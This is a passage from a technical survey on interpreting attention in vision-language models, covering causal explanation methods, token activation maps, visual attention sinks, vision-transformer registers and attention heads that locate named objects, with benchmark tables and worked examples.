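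The word "causal" fits if the candidate explanations found with the graph are then tested by intervening on the input. The original CLEANN algorithm does this by removing each candidate set from the input, running the model again, and accepting the set only if the prediction changes. The graph only determines the order in which CLEANN tries the sets, and it does this well for text. In film reviews of 60 tokens, CLEANN's explanations averaged 3.5 tokens, against 13.1 for a search guided directly by attention weights.

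Ben Melech Stan and colleagues write that their explanation relies solely on attention in the last layer. They report no second run with the marked patches masked, so the effect of those patches on the answer remains a hypothesis. They also suggest that models like LLaVA implicitly learn causal structure, but the algorithm would produce a graph from almost any attention map, so getting one is no evidence that the model has learned such structure.

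Masking would be easy to add, but it might reveal little. A shirt covers many patches, and if the model can read "yellow" from any of them, removing a handful will leave the answer unchanged. The important patches may also lie outside the shirt. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used causal tracing, which measures how interventions on a model's internal states affect its output. They found that image tokens with a strong causal effect often lie outside the region the question is about. A set of patches that falls neatly on the shirt may therefore look convincing without affecting the answer, and starting from the 50 highest attention weights could miss the patches that do affect it.

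### Newer maps for generated words

Later methods address problems that LVLM-Interpret inherited from older models, which produced a single answer rather than a sentence. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed that the heatmap for a word often also highlights image regions related to earlier words. If a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate.

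Token Activation Map (TAM) builds its heatmap from each image token's vector at the end of the network, rather than from attention weights. It computes how strongly each vector would predict the word in question. It then subtracts the maps of earlier words, scaled to remove as much of the overlap as possible, and filters out isolated bright patches.

Suppose the map for "fork" is 0.9 on the fork and 0.6 on the plate, and the map for "plate" is 0.1 on the fork and 0.8 on the plate. The best scaling factor for the "plate" map is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) / (0.1² + 0.8²), or about 0.88. Subtracting the scaled map from the "fork" map leaves 0.81 on the fork and slightly less than zero on the plate, which TAM sets to zero. The subtraction assumes the overlap is interference. If the model used the plate to recognise the fork beside it, TAM would remove that evidence too.

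*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) refines this with a method called ERCR. An object that falls across patch boundaries can produce a fragmented map, so ERCR runs the image at three sizes and averages the maps. It also changes how much each earlier word counts in the subtraction.

Both teams scored their maps against raw attention on captions written by Qwen2-VL-2B. One score measures how well the map for an object's name overlaps with a human outline of the object. The other measures how much of the image stays dark for words such as "is" and "the". The last column is their harmonic mean. Liang and colleagues also scored the two Intel tools:

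| Method | Overlap with the object | Dark for function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.2 | 92.9 | 15.1 |
| LVLM-Interpret | 10.0 | 82.9 | 17.8 |
| VL-InterpreT | 16.3 | 39.5 | 23.1 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| ERCR | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

The newer maps are easier to read, but a low overlap doesn't mean that attention was in the wrong place. A map that marks only three of the 30 patches an object covers has an overlap of 10%, even though all three are on the object. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores measure plausibility, meaning whether a map looks right to a person. They avoided removal tests because changing the image can make the model write a different sentence, leaving no matching word to compare.

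Liang and colleagues solved this by keeping the sentence fixed and recomputing only the probability of the word. Deleting the 30% of the image that ERCR ranked highest cut that probability by a factor of about 11 on average. The factor was about 9 for TAM and 7 for the uncorrected map that TAM starts from. This suggests the corrections make the maps more faithful as well as tidier. Raw attention and LVLM-Interpret weren't part of this comparison, so their low scores in the table measure only plausibility.

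Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, address a different weakness, the need to choose heads and layers. They measure the model's uncertainty about its next word by the entropy of its predictions, and compute how sensitive that entropy is to each image token:

$$H=-\sum_{y}p(y)\log p(y),\qquad s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial H}{\partial v_i}\right\rVert$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of word $y$, $v_i$ is now the vector of image token $i$ as it enters the language model, and $s_i$ is that token's brightness in the map.

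They compared their entropy maps with ViCrop, which picks a region using processed attention rather than raw weights. On questions about text in photographs, the overlap with the correct region was 0.29 for the entropy maps and 0.14 for ViCrop. They also cropped the highlighted regions and gave them to the model as extra images. On V*, a benchmark of small details in crowded scenes, this raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 57.6% to 73.3%, compared with 61.8% for ViCrop. On GQA, whose questions depend more on the whole scene, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell slightly, from 61.0% to 59.5%.

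The gain on V* shows that the regions contained useful evidence, but not that the model's first answer relied on them. A crop helps most when the model had previously used the region poorly. The entropy map is also not tied to a particular answer. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", entropy peaks when each has a probability of 0.5. Its gradient there is zero however strongly the image affects the choice, so the map would be blank if LLaVA gave both answers about the truck's door equal probability.

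## Image patches that attract attention whatever the word

When a user selects the word "knife" in an attention display, some of the brightest patches may have nothing to do with a knife. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines such patches in LLaVA-1.5. In one picture, the same irrelevant patches lit up for "knife", for "cup", and for the other words in the instructions and the model's answer.

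Text-only models similarly put a lot of attention weight on the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that opens every input, and on punctuation and line breaks. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks, and Kang and colleagues call the image patches visual attention sinks.

### Recognising a sink

The bright patches stayed in place when the word changed, so Kang and colleagues looked for the cause in the patches themselves. LLaVA-1.5 places the image before the question, so its image tokens have the same keys whatever the user asks. A patch whose key matches almost any query will be bright for almost any word.

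The researchers found a marker for these patches in the hidden states. Each token's vector in the 7B model has 4,096 entries. Entries 1415 and 2533 were extremely large in the irrelevant patches but not in the patches that matched the word. The beginning-of-sequence token has its extreme values in the same two entries. LLaVA inherited them from LLaMA-2, the language model it was built on.

To score a token $x$, the researchers take the larger of these entries and divide it by the root mean square of the whole vector:

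$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}x_k^2}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries. A token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20. At that score, one entry accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length (20² / 4,096), compared with 0.02% for an average entry.

Across 100 questions, the image tokens with high attention separated clearly into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The sinks appeared in the second layer and persisted to the last. The hidden-state entries that identify sinks differ between models (in Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, they are 458 and 2570), so a display needs a separate list for each language model.

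A token's location is much less useful for identifying sinks. In Pascal-VOC images, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, but so were 82.9% of all image tokens.

### Why softmax favours sinks

A row of attention weights has to sum to 1, even when nothing in the input is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this constraint as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. A head with no relevant input can put its weight on a token with a very short value vector, which keeps the weighted sum close to zero.

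A sink needs a large score to take nearly all of the attention. If 576 ordinary image tokens each have a score of 0, a single sink takes 99% of the weight when the exponential of its score is 99 times the sum of the others' exponentials. This requires a score of about 11, which an unusually well-aligned key can produce.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models can't solve some tasks without a sink. One such task is to output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model that does this with a small enough error must put nearly all its attention on the first token at non-trigger positions. Otherwise it would have to shrink the ordinary tokens' values to output zero, but it needs those values for the average. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees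 only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

Attention based on ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, can solve the same task without a sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise reports experiments in which language models that used sigmoid attention without normalisation had no sinks, but the sinks returned when the weights were normalised.

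These results explain why a model needs a sink somewhere, but not why an image patch would become one when the beginning-of-sequence token is available.

### Masking the sinks

Kang and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5's answers depend on the visual sinks by blocking the text tokens from attending to them. Performance hardly changed on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, but it fell significantly when they masked the same number of random image tokens instead. They also multiplied each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done for BERT. By this measure, the sinks contributed less than the average image token.

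The comparison with random tokens is a little unfair because the sinks stay in much the same places from layer to layer, while Kang and colleagues drew new random tokens in every layer. Masking eight random tokens per layer would affect about 36% of the 576 image tokens in at least one of the 32 layers. They acknowledge the inconsistency, which they could have avoided by drawing one random set for all layers. It doesn't affect the more important result, that the model answered about as well without the sinks.

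### Moving their attention elsewhere

Kang and colleagues reasoned that moving attention weight from the sinks to the rest of the image could help the model. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), selects heads that put at least 20% of their weight on the image and most of that on patches other than sinks. In these heads, it moves 60% of the weight on all sinks, including those in the text, to the other image patches in proportion to their existing weights.

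Suppose a word's row has 0.40 on the beginning-of-sequence token, 0.10 on an image sink, 0.05 on the knife, 0.35 on other patches and 0.10 on ordinary words. VAR takes 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 from the two sinks and divides it among the non-sink patches in proportion to their weights, which total 0.40. The knife receives 0.05/0.40 of the 0.30, which raises its weight from 0.05 to about 0.088. The weights of the other non-sink patches grow by the same factor of 1.75, so the patches' ranking doesn't change.

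VAR improved all six models on every benchmark the researchers report, without any training. The table shows accuracy on three of these benchmarks. VizWiz is a VQA dataset, and the truck and shirt examples for LVLM-Interpret come from MMVP.

| Model | GQA | VizWiz | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 53.7 | 3.3 → 9.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.3 → 64.9 | 53.6 → 57.2 | 24.7 → 28.0 |
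| LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B | 64.7 → 65.1 | 57.5 → 58.8 | 36.0 → 39.1 |
| VILA-13B | 63.3 → 63.6 | 60.6 → 64.2 | 23.1 → 28.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.5 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 52.1 → 55.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63.2 → 63.5 | 63.0 → 65.1 | 51.3 → 56.7 |

Many of the gains are under one point, and the researchers tuned the settings on a random tenth of some of the same benchmarks. Still, the gains are consistent across models, which makes them hard to dismiss.

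In an ablation that applied the redistribution to every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers and scored 0 on all three benchmarks tested. This suggests that the sinks' weight is not all surplus. The result is consistent with many heads using sinks to stay inactive, since taking the weight away would force those heads to add something to the output.

### Borrowed attention in newer models

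Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten newer VLMs and proposed an answer to why an image patch becomes a sink. They first find the text token that receives the most attention from the question, the text sink. An image token becomes a visual sink when its key points in the same direction as the text sink's key, so that queries seeking the text sink also match the patch. They measure the alignment after subtracting the average image key $\bar{k}$:

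$$c_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar{k})\cdot(k_t-\bar{k})}{\lVert k_j-\bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_t-\bar{k}\rVert}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$ and $k_t$ is the key of the text sink. In the seven models with substantial sinks, this measure ranked a sink above an ordinary image token at least 99% of the time. The overall length of the hidden state did so 80% of the time on average and only 25% in the worst model. This is a reason to check a detector before using it on a new model family, although it isn't quite a test of Kang and colleagues' score, which uses particular entries of the vector.

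The researchers also created sinks by giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key. Those tokens then took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. With random keys of the same length, the tokens took at most 9%. The tests used only 20 images, but the effect is very large.

They then removed the visual sinks by changing only the part of each key that points towards the text sink. The test questions came from V*, which provides a bounding box for the object each question is about.

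| Model | Brightest patch on the object, before | After | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% | 97% |

In these four models, the brightest patch of the original map was never on the object. Removing the sinks helped a lot, but Pixtral's brightest patch still missed the object in 84% of images.

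Attention to the object didn't rise. The freed weight went back to the text sink, and the object became the brightest patch only because attention to the image sinks fell. When Zhang and colleagues instead forced the freed weight onto the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same. This casts doubt on Kang and colleagues' explanation that VAR works by giving the image more attention, though VAR changes only selected heads and the two teams tested different models.

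Some models don't have this problem. Sinks take 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same vision encoder but a different language model. In Gemma 4, most layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the text sink. Image patches act as sinks instead, and because their values have an ordinary size, they contribute to the output. Removing these sinks changed Gemma 4's output noticeably and didn't make the attention map cleaner.

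### Artefacts in the vision encoder

Researchers had found a related effect in vision transformers before they studied it in VLMs. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes bright specks in the attention maps of several image models. The specks came from about 2% of the tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as those of the other tokens. Most of these tokens came from patches that looked like their neighbours.

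These tokens had lost much of their local information. A simple classifier identified a token's position in the image 22.8% of the time from one of these tokens and 41.7% of the time from an ordinary one. But they were far more useful for recognising what the whole image showed. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given one such token was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

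One remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Training with registers removed the long vectors from the image tokens and made the attention maps smoother. A method that finds objects using the model's features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP. Registers originally required retraining the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids this by editing the neurons that produce the long vectors.

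A VLM can inherit these artefacts from its encoder. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found three to five of them per image in LLaVA-1.5. Each received 1.13% of the output words' attention on average, compared with 1.27% for a sink that arose in the language model and 0.15% for an ordinary image token. The artefacts' extreme values were in different entries from those Kang and colleagues used.

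The encoder's sinks carried useful information. When Luo and colleagues decoded them into words, the words often named the main subject, such as "cat" or "person". A model that received only the sink tokens did well on questions about simple scenes as a whole, but removing those tokens helped with questions about local details. The results of masking sinks on POPE may therefore not apply to every kind of sink or question.

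Studies disagree somewhat about how much the encoder's sinks matter. Fan and colleagues found that the language model largely doesn't use them and develops its own, which are almost identical from one image to the next. *CAPA* (2026) reports that even among the tokens above Kang and colleagues' threshold, some contribute little and others a lot. A display should therefore let users hide sinks without implying that the model doesn't need them. Even when a sink is informative, its position is misleading, because a bright patch of wall may hold information about the cat across the room.

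### Early, middle and late layers

How much a bright patch reveals also depends on the layer. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, compared attention maps across instructions and found that the same regions scored highest in the early layers, whether the question was about a dog's colour or the presence of a scooter. They then blocked attention to image tokens in different layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured accuracy on GQA:

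| Layers | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62.0% |
| 1–2 | Mask the 10% of image tokens with the most attention | 62.0% |
| 1–2 | Mask all image tokens | 57.4% |
| 1–2 | Move all image attention to one token | 62.0% |
| 9–15 | Mask the 10% with the most attention | 54.1% |
| 9–15 | Mask the 10% with the least attention | 61.9% |
| 26 onwards | Discard all image tokens | 61.9% |

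In the first layer, the model needed an image token as an attention sink, but any image token would do. In layers 2 to 7, system prompt tokens could serve as sinks instead, with almost no loss of accuracy. This fits the softmax explanation well. The researchers divide the model's work into three stages: early layers identify the task from the text, middle layers bring in information from a few relevant patches, and late layers turn the result into a fluent answer.

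High attention is therefore much more informative in the middle layers, but sinks occur there too. When the researchers kept only about ten image tokens, choosing them by their effect on the attention output worked better than choosing them by attention weight. On MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers, the first method scored 31.9 and the second 25.4.

In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) extend the observation about fixed regions to the last layers. They asked about the price of an espresso, the time, and the scene in general for a picture of a café. In the early and final layers, attention fell on nearly the same places for all three prompts. In the middle layers, it moved to the menu board for the first question and to the clock for the second. A user who looked only at the last layer might wrongly conclude that the model never linked the question about the time to the clock. LVLM-Interpret's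 causal graph has this weakness because it relies on attention in the last layer.

### Correcting the map

The most direct correction is to hide the sinks, which Kang and colleagues suggest as a way to make the map more readable. This requires only a reliable detector, and it changes the display without changing the model's answer. The tool should then rescale the colours, or the remaining patches will stay as dim as before.

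Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested how useful a cleaned map is by cropping the region with the most attention and giving the crop to the model as a second image. With Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, 78% of crops from the raw map missed the object, compared with 10% of crops from the cleaned map.

Another correction needs no detector. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, run the model twice on the same picture, once with the user's question $q$ and once with the prompt "Write a general description of the image." They then divide the first attention map by the second, patch by patch:

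$$A_{\mathrm{rel}}(x,q)=\frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

Here $x$ is the picture and $q'$ is the general prompt. The result is called relative attention. Both maps show attention from the start of the answer, averaged over heads.

Suppose the user asks about a knife, and a patch of wall is a sink:

| Patch | General prompt | Knife question | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink on the wall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
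| Knife | 0.01 | 0.06 | 6 | 0.05 |
| Dark corner | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0009 |

The sink is the brightest patch in the raw map, five times as bright as the knife. The knife has a higher ratio than the sink, but the dark corner has an even higher one with only 0.1% of the attention, so division can turn a tiny fluctuation into the brightest spot on the map.

Adding a small constant to both maps before dividing reduces this problem. With a constant of 0.005, the ratios become 1 for the sink, 4.3 for the knife and 1.2 for the corner. Subtracting the maps would also keep the corner dark, but it is more sensitive to changes in the sink's weight. If that weight rose from 0.30 to 0.36, the sink's difference of 0.06 would exceed the knife's 0.05, while its ratio would be only 1.2.

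The general prompt also directs more attention to some patches than to others. If the knife is the main subject of the picture, a request for a description may already give it a weight of 0.05. If the weight then rises to 0.06, the ratio is only 1.2, and the knife barely shows on the corrected map.

In *MVI-Bench*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used relative attention to investigate a suspicious correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that a picture contained two books, but the attention map highlighted a receipt. The researchers suspected that the model had counted two overlapping books as one and the receipt as the other. When they masked the receipt, the answer changed, so it had depended on the receipt.

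### Changing the word

Users can make a similar comparison in any tool that lets them select different words. Take one head in a decoder that places the image before the question, so the keys $k_j$ stay fixed. Dividing the weight that "knife" puts on patch $j$ by the weight that "cup" puts on it gives

$$\frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{knife},j}}{\alpha_{\mathrm{cup},j}}=C\,\exp\left(\frac{(q_{\mathrm{knife}}-q_{\mathrm{cup}})\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

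where $C$ is the same for every patch. Whatever the two queries have in common cancels out, including the part that matches a sink. Only the difference between the words can change the ranking of the patches in this ratio.

To check for such a patch without any calculation, a user can select "knife" and then "cup" in the same head and layer and see whether the bright region moves. If it moves from the knife to the cup, the attention depends on the word. If it stays on the same patch of wall, that patch is probably a sink. VL-InterpreT's animation automates much of this check.

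The words being compared should name things in different parts of the picture. "Knife" and "blade" may rightly highlight the same patches, and so may "knife" and "fork" if they lie side by side. It also helps to try several middle layers, since the early and late layers may show the same regions for any word.

To compare two prompts more precisely, Song and Yoo take the 5% of image tokens that receive the most attention for each prompt. They then divide the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. With 576 image tokens, each set has about 29. If 20 are the same, the overlap is 20/38, or 53%, while two random sets would overlap by about 3%. A high overlap for unrelated words is a strong sign that the map reflects the picture or the model more than the word.

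The check is harder to interpret when image tokens can attend to the question, as in PaliGemma. Replacing "knife" with "cup" in the question then changes the keys as well as the query, so even an attention sink could move. Selecting two words within the same question avoids this problem because both words attend to the same image tokens.

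## The few attention heads that locate named objects

Switching between words shows whether a bright region depends on the word, but not whether a head reliably highlights the right object across many pictures. To measure that, researchers compare attention maps with boxes and outlines that people have drawn. Most heads do badly on this test, but a few do very well.

### Early scores for single heads

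Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2020), in *What Does BERT with Vision Look At?*, scored all 144 attention heads of VisualBERT, a joint-stream model whose image tokens are detected objects. They used Flickr30K Entities, a set of photographs with caption phrases that people have linked to boxes in the image. For each phrase and head, they took the object with the largest attention weight and counted it as correct if its box overlapped the phrase's linked box by at least half.

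The best head was right for 50.8% of the phrases. Always choosing the object that the detector was most confident about scored 17.3%. VisualBERT had learned from captions without any links between phrases and boxes, so nobody had trained the head to do this. *VisualBERT* (2019), the longer version of the paper, describes a model that did learn from these links through an extra attention layer and scored 71.3% on the test set.

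The 17.3% baseline is weak because it picks the same object for every phrase in a caption. Like VL-InterpreT's mask correlation, the accuracy figure ignores how much attention weight a head puts on the image, so Li and colleagues separately marked the heads that put more than 20% there.

Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Behind the Scene*, used a better control. In LXMERT and in UNITER, a joint-stream model, they compared the weight between a phrase and its object with the weight between random pairs from the same picture. The table shows the average weight in UNITER's strongest head for each type of object.

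| Type of object | Image-to-text, linked | Image-to-text, random | Text-to-image, linked | Text-to-image, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.285 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.047 |
| Instruments | 0.244 | 0.091 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| People | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Clothing | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The strength of the association varies by type of object. The attention weight from a word for an animal to that animal is about three times the weight to a random object, while words for clothing show no preference. In image-to-text attention, all four types show a clear preference.

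The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the weights of all 144 heads to decide whether a phrase and an object belong together. It was right 52.0% of the time for UNITER and 53.7% for LXMERT, where guessing would score 50%. These scores don't necessarily contradict the VisualBERT result, because Li and colleagues compared objects within one picture, whereas the classifier needed a rule that worked for every picture. A weight of 0.1 may be the highest in one picture and unremarkable in another. So a heatmap may be good for showing which object best matches a word but poor for showing whether any object matches it.

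They also used a classifier to name the type of object in a linked pair from LXMERT's attention. It scored 54.5%, far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight types. But the same classifier scored 66.0% on an untrained LXMERT with random weights, so its above-chance score on the trained model is not evidence of what that model had learned.

Both studies used detected objects. *One does not fit all!* (2022) repeats the VisualBERT test on models that receive several kinds of image token. Heads generally scored lower with square patches than with detected objects on Flickr30K or with grid features on GQA.

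### Reading a bounding box from three heads

Patches were less of an obstacle in newer models. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues, from the same team that studied visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5, looked for heads that locate objects in ten decoder VLMs. They used RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with short descriptions, such as "giraffe on the far right", and a human-marked region for each description.

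They took the attention row of the description's last token, often the full stop, because in a decoder this token can draw on the whole description. For each head, they computed two numbers from this row:

$$S=\sum_{i}\alpha_i,\qquad H=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n\log p_n,\qquad p_n=\frac{|C_n|}{\sum_{m}|C_m|}$$

$S$ is the total weight on the image tokens. $H$, the spatial entropy, measures how scattered that weight is. To compute $H$, the researchers mark every patch with above-average weight and group touching patches into clusters. $|C_n|$ is the number of patches in cluster $n$.

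Suppose a head marks 20 patches. If 18 of them form one cluster and 2 form another, $H$ is 0.33. If they form ten separate pairs, $H$ is 2.30. (The paper gives the range of $H$ as 0 to 1, but the printed formula has no such ceiling.)

Kang and colleagues kept only heads whose average $S$ over 1,000 picture-description pairs was above a threshold (0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B). For each pair, they then listed the ten remaining heads with the lowest spatial entropy, and ranked the heads by how often they appeared in these lists.

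None of these steps uses the human-marked regions, so the regions provide an independent check. This check is needed because an attention sink could pass both tests. For example, attention concentrated on one patch of wall forms a single cluster. In every model, the heads that were selected more often also overlapped better with the human-marked regions, with a rank correlation above 0.7.

To get a box, the researchers smooth the maps of the top three heads, add them together and keep the patches with above-average values. They then draw the tightest box around the largest connected group of these patches. The table shows the share of correct boxes on the validation sets of RefCOCO and two related datasets.

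| Method | Added training for this task | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM-17B | Yes | 92.8% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Ferret-13B | Yes | 89.5% | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| Shikra-13B | Yes | 87.8% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | No | 87.2% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | No | 86.5% | 80.1% | 82.3% |
| GroundVLP | No | 65.0% | 68.8% | 74.7% |

Three heads perform nearly as well as several models with added training, although the best of those models still perform better. SAM, a separate segmentation model, uses the box to produce an exact outline. With SAM, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 74.2 on RefCOCO, compared with 74.1 for LISA-7B, a VLM trained to produce outlines.

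When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to write the coordinates instead, it was right for only 2.9% of the RefCOCOg descriptions. So the attention weights contain far more information about location than the model's written answers do. Kang and colleagues call the model's ability to locate objects innate, but they suggest that it may come from earlier training on box coordinates.

Adding more heads makes the maps worse. The outline score, averaged over the ten models, was 67.1 with three heads and 58.9 with five. A display that averages all the heads of a layer can therefore hide a good map.

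A user who selects the word "giraffe" also sees a different row from the one used for these scores. But the method seems to work for single words too. In a test with DeepSeek-VL-7B on captions that mention several objects, the researchers used the nouns' rows and scored 66.7, compared with 65.7 for F-LMM, which is trained to turn attention maps into outlines.

In one failure, the image showed a row of bananas and the description was "third from right". One of the three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B attended to both the third and the fourth banana, so its attention did not single out the one described.

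### Masking the heads

The boxes show that the information is present in these heads, but not that the model uses it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, tested this by masking heads, that is, by setting their output to zero. They asked each model to write the coordinates of a described object and scored every head by the attention weight it put inside the human-marked box:

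$$\Theta_h=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t\in Q_s}\sum_{j\in K_s}\alpha_h(t,j)$$

Here $S$ is the set of examples, $Q_s$ contains the tokens of the model's answer, and $K_s$ contains the image tokens that overlap the box. The researchers call the heads with the highest scores visual retrieval heads. They used 200 examples to choose the heads and 8,611 others to test the effect of masking them. The table shows the share of correct boxes on RefCOCO.

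| Model | No heads masked | 20 random heads masked | Top 20 heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 32.0% |

Twenty heads are 2.6% of the total in the smaller of these models and 1.7% in the larger ones. In seven other VLMs, masking the top 20 heads reduced accuracy to between 5% and 21%, while masking random heads lowered it by at most 8 points.

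After masking, the models could still write a box in the correct format, but usually in the wrong place. This makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation.

In the examples Park and colleagues show, the attention map averaged over all heads concentrates on the described object, and so does the map of the top 20 heads alone. The map of the remaining heads mostly lacks this concentration, partly because the researchers selected the top 20 for putting the most weight on the object. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence because the selection doesn't guarantee it.

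In Qwen2.5-VL, masking the top head lowered accuracy by about one point and masking the top five lowered it to 79%, but masking the top ten lowered it to 10%. The heads seem to be partly redundant, so pruning a single head in VisQA may be too weak a test of that head's importance.

Random heads are a lenient control, though, because they can come from any layer and may barely attend to the image, whereas the top 20 on RefCOCO all lie in the middle layers (14 to 20 of 28, or 17 to 24 of 36). A stricter control would use heads from the same layers that attend to the image equally strongly, but not to the described object. A comparison with heads selected by earlier methods, including that of Kang and colleagues, partly fills this gap, since masking those heads did much less damage than masking the top 20.

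That comparison also suggests that the neatest map isn't always the most important one for the answer. But the test favours Park and colleagues' heads, because they measured attention while the model was writing the coordinates, whereas Kang and colleagues measured it at the end of the description. When Park and colleagues measured attention at the prompt tokens instead, masking the 20 heads this selected left Qwen3-VL with 51% accuracy rather than 20%. The switch made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-VL.

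Five to ten labelled examples are enough to find these heads, giving nearly the same top 20 as 200 examples. The heads' positions also transfer between VLMs built on the same language model. Masking the heads at the positions found in Magma-8B reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B from 85.8% to 5.8%, although the two models have different vision encoders.

### Browsing and measuring

Someone who tries a few heads in a display and finds one that highlights the knife has found one example. These studies go further in four ways, though not every study does all four.

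| Study | Rule for choosing heads | Human-marked targets | Separate test data | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Highest accuracy | Yes | No | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Largest average weight | Yes | No | No |
| Kang and colleagues | Weight on the image and spatial entropy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Park and colleagues | Weight inside the box | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using the same heads for every picture matters because a model has hundreds of heads, and some of them will look right in any one picture. When Kang and colleagues chose the heads with the tidiest maps separately for each picture, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on RefCOCO was 67.4%, compared with 87.2% when they used the same three heads throughout. A user who flips through the heads until one looks convincing is also choosing separately for each picture, but without a threshold or an entropy score.

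With human-marked targets, users don't have to judge by eye whether the bright area fits the object. VL-InterpreT's correlation of attention with masks also avoids this judgment. Testing the chosen heads on separate data shows whether they work on new pictures, and intervening on them shows whether the model depends on them.

In *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) selected the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that attend unusually strongly to the image and made heatmaps of their attention for 100 photographs. As in Song and Yoo's café picture, attention focused on the relevant regions in the middle layers, then drifted back in the last layers towards regions that had been bright in the first layers. Yang and colleagues think this drift causes the model to describe objects that aren't there, and report that redirecting the last layers' attention to the regions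 from the middle layers improved factual accuracy. But they judged by eye whether the regions were relevant, so their account of where attention goes is less reliable than the box scores.

### Attributes, relations, counts and absent objects

Most of this evidence concerns noun phrases for things visible in the picture. Li and colleagues also tested whether other words attend to the object named by a noun they are grammatically connected to. In "two brown dogs", for example, both "two" and "brown" should attend to the dogs.

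| Word | Its object | Best head | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number word | The thing counted | 67.4% | 23.2% |
| Adjective | The thing described | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| Verb | Its subject | 44.6% | 23.2% |
| Punctuation mark | The noun it attaches to | 48.8% | 23.3% |

The best head for punctuation (last row) scored higher than the best head for adjectives, even though a comma doesn't describe anything. Punctuation may have picked up information from nearby words, or the head may simply attend to the main subject of the caption. So when "brown" highlights a dog, the display doesn't show that the model has linked the word to the dog's colour, and when a number word highlights some dogs, it doesn't show that the model has counted them.

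Cao and colleagues found that one head in UNITER had an average attention weight of 0.311 between objects connected by "wearing", such as a person and a hat, compared with 0.049 for random pairs. The caption's wording contributed little to such links. A classifier that used attention to detect whether two objects were related was right 69.8% of the time with the correct caption and 64.7% with an unrelated one.

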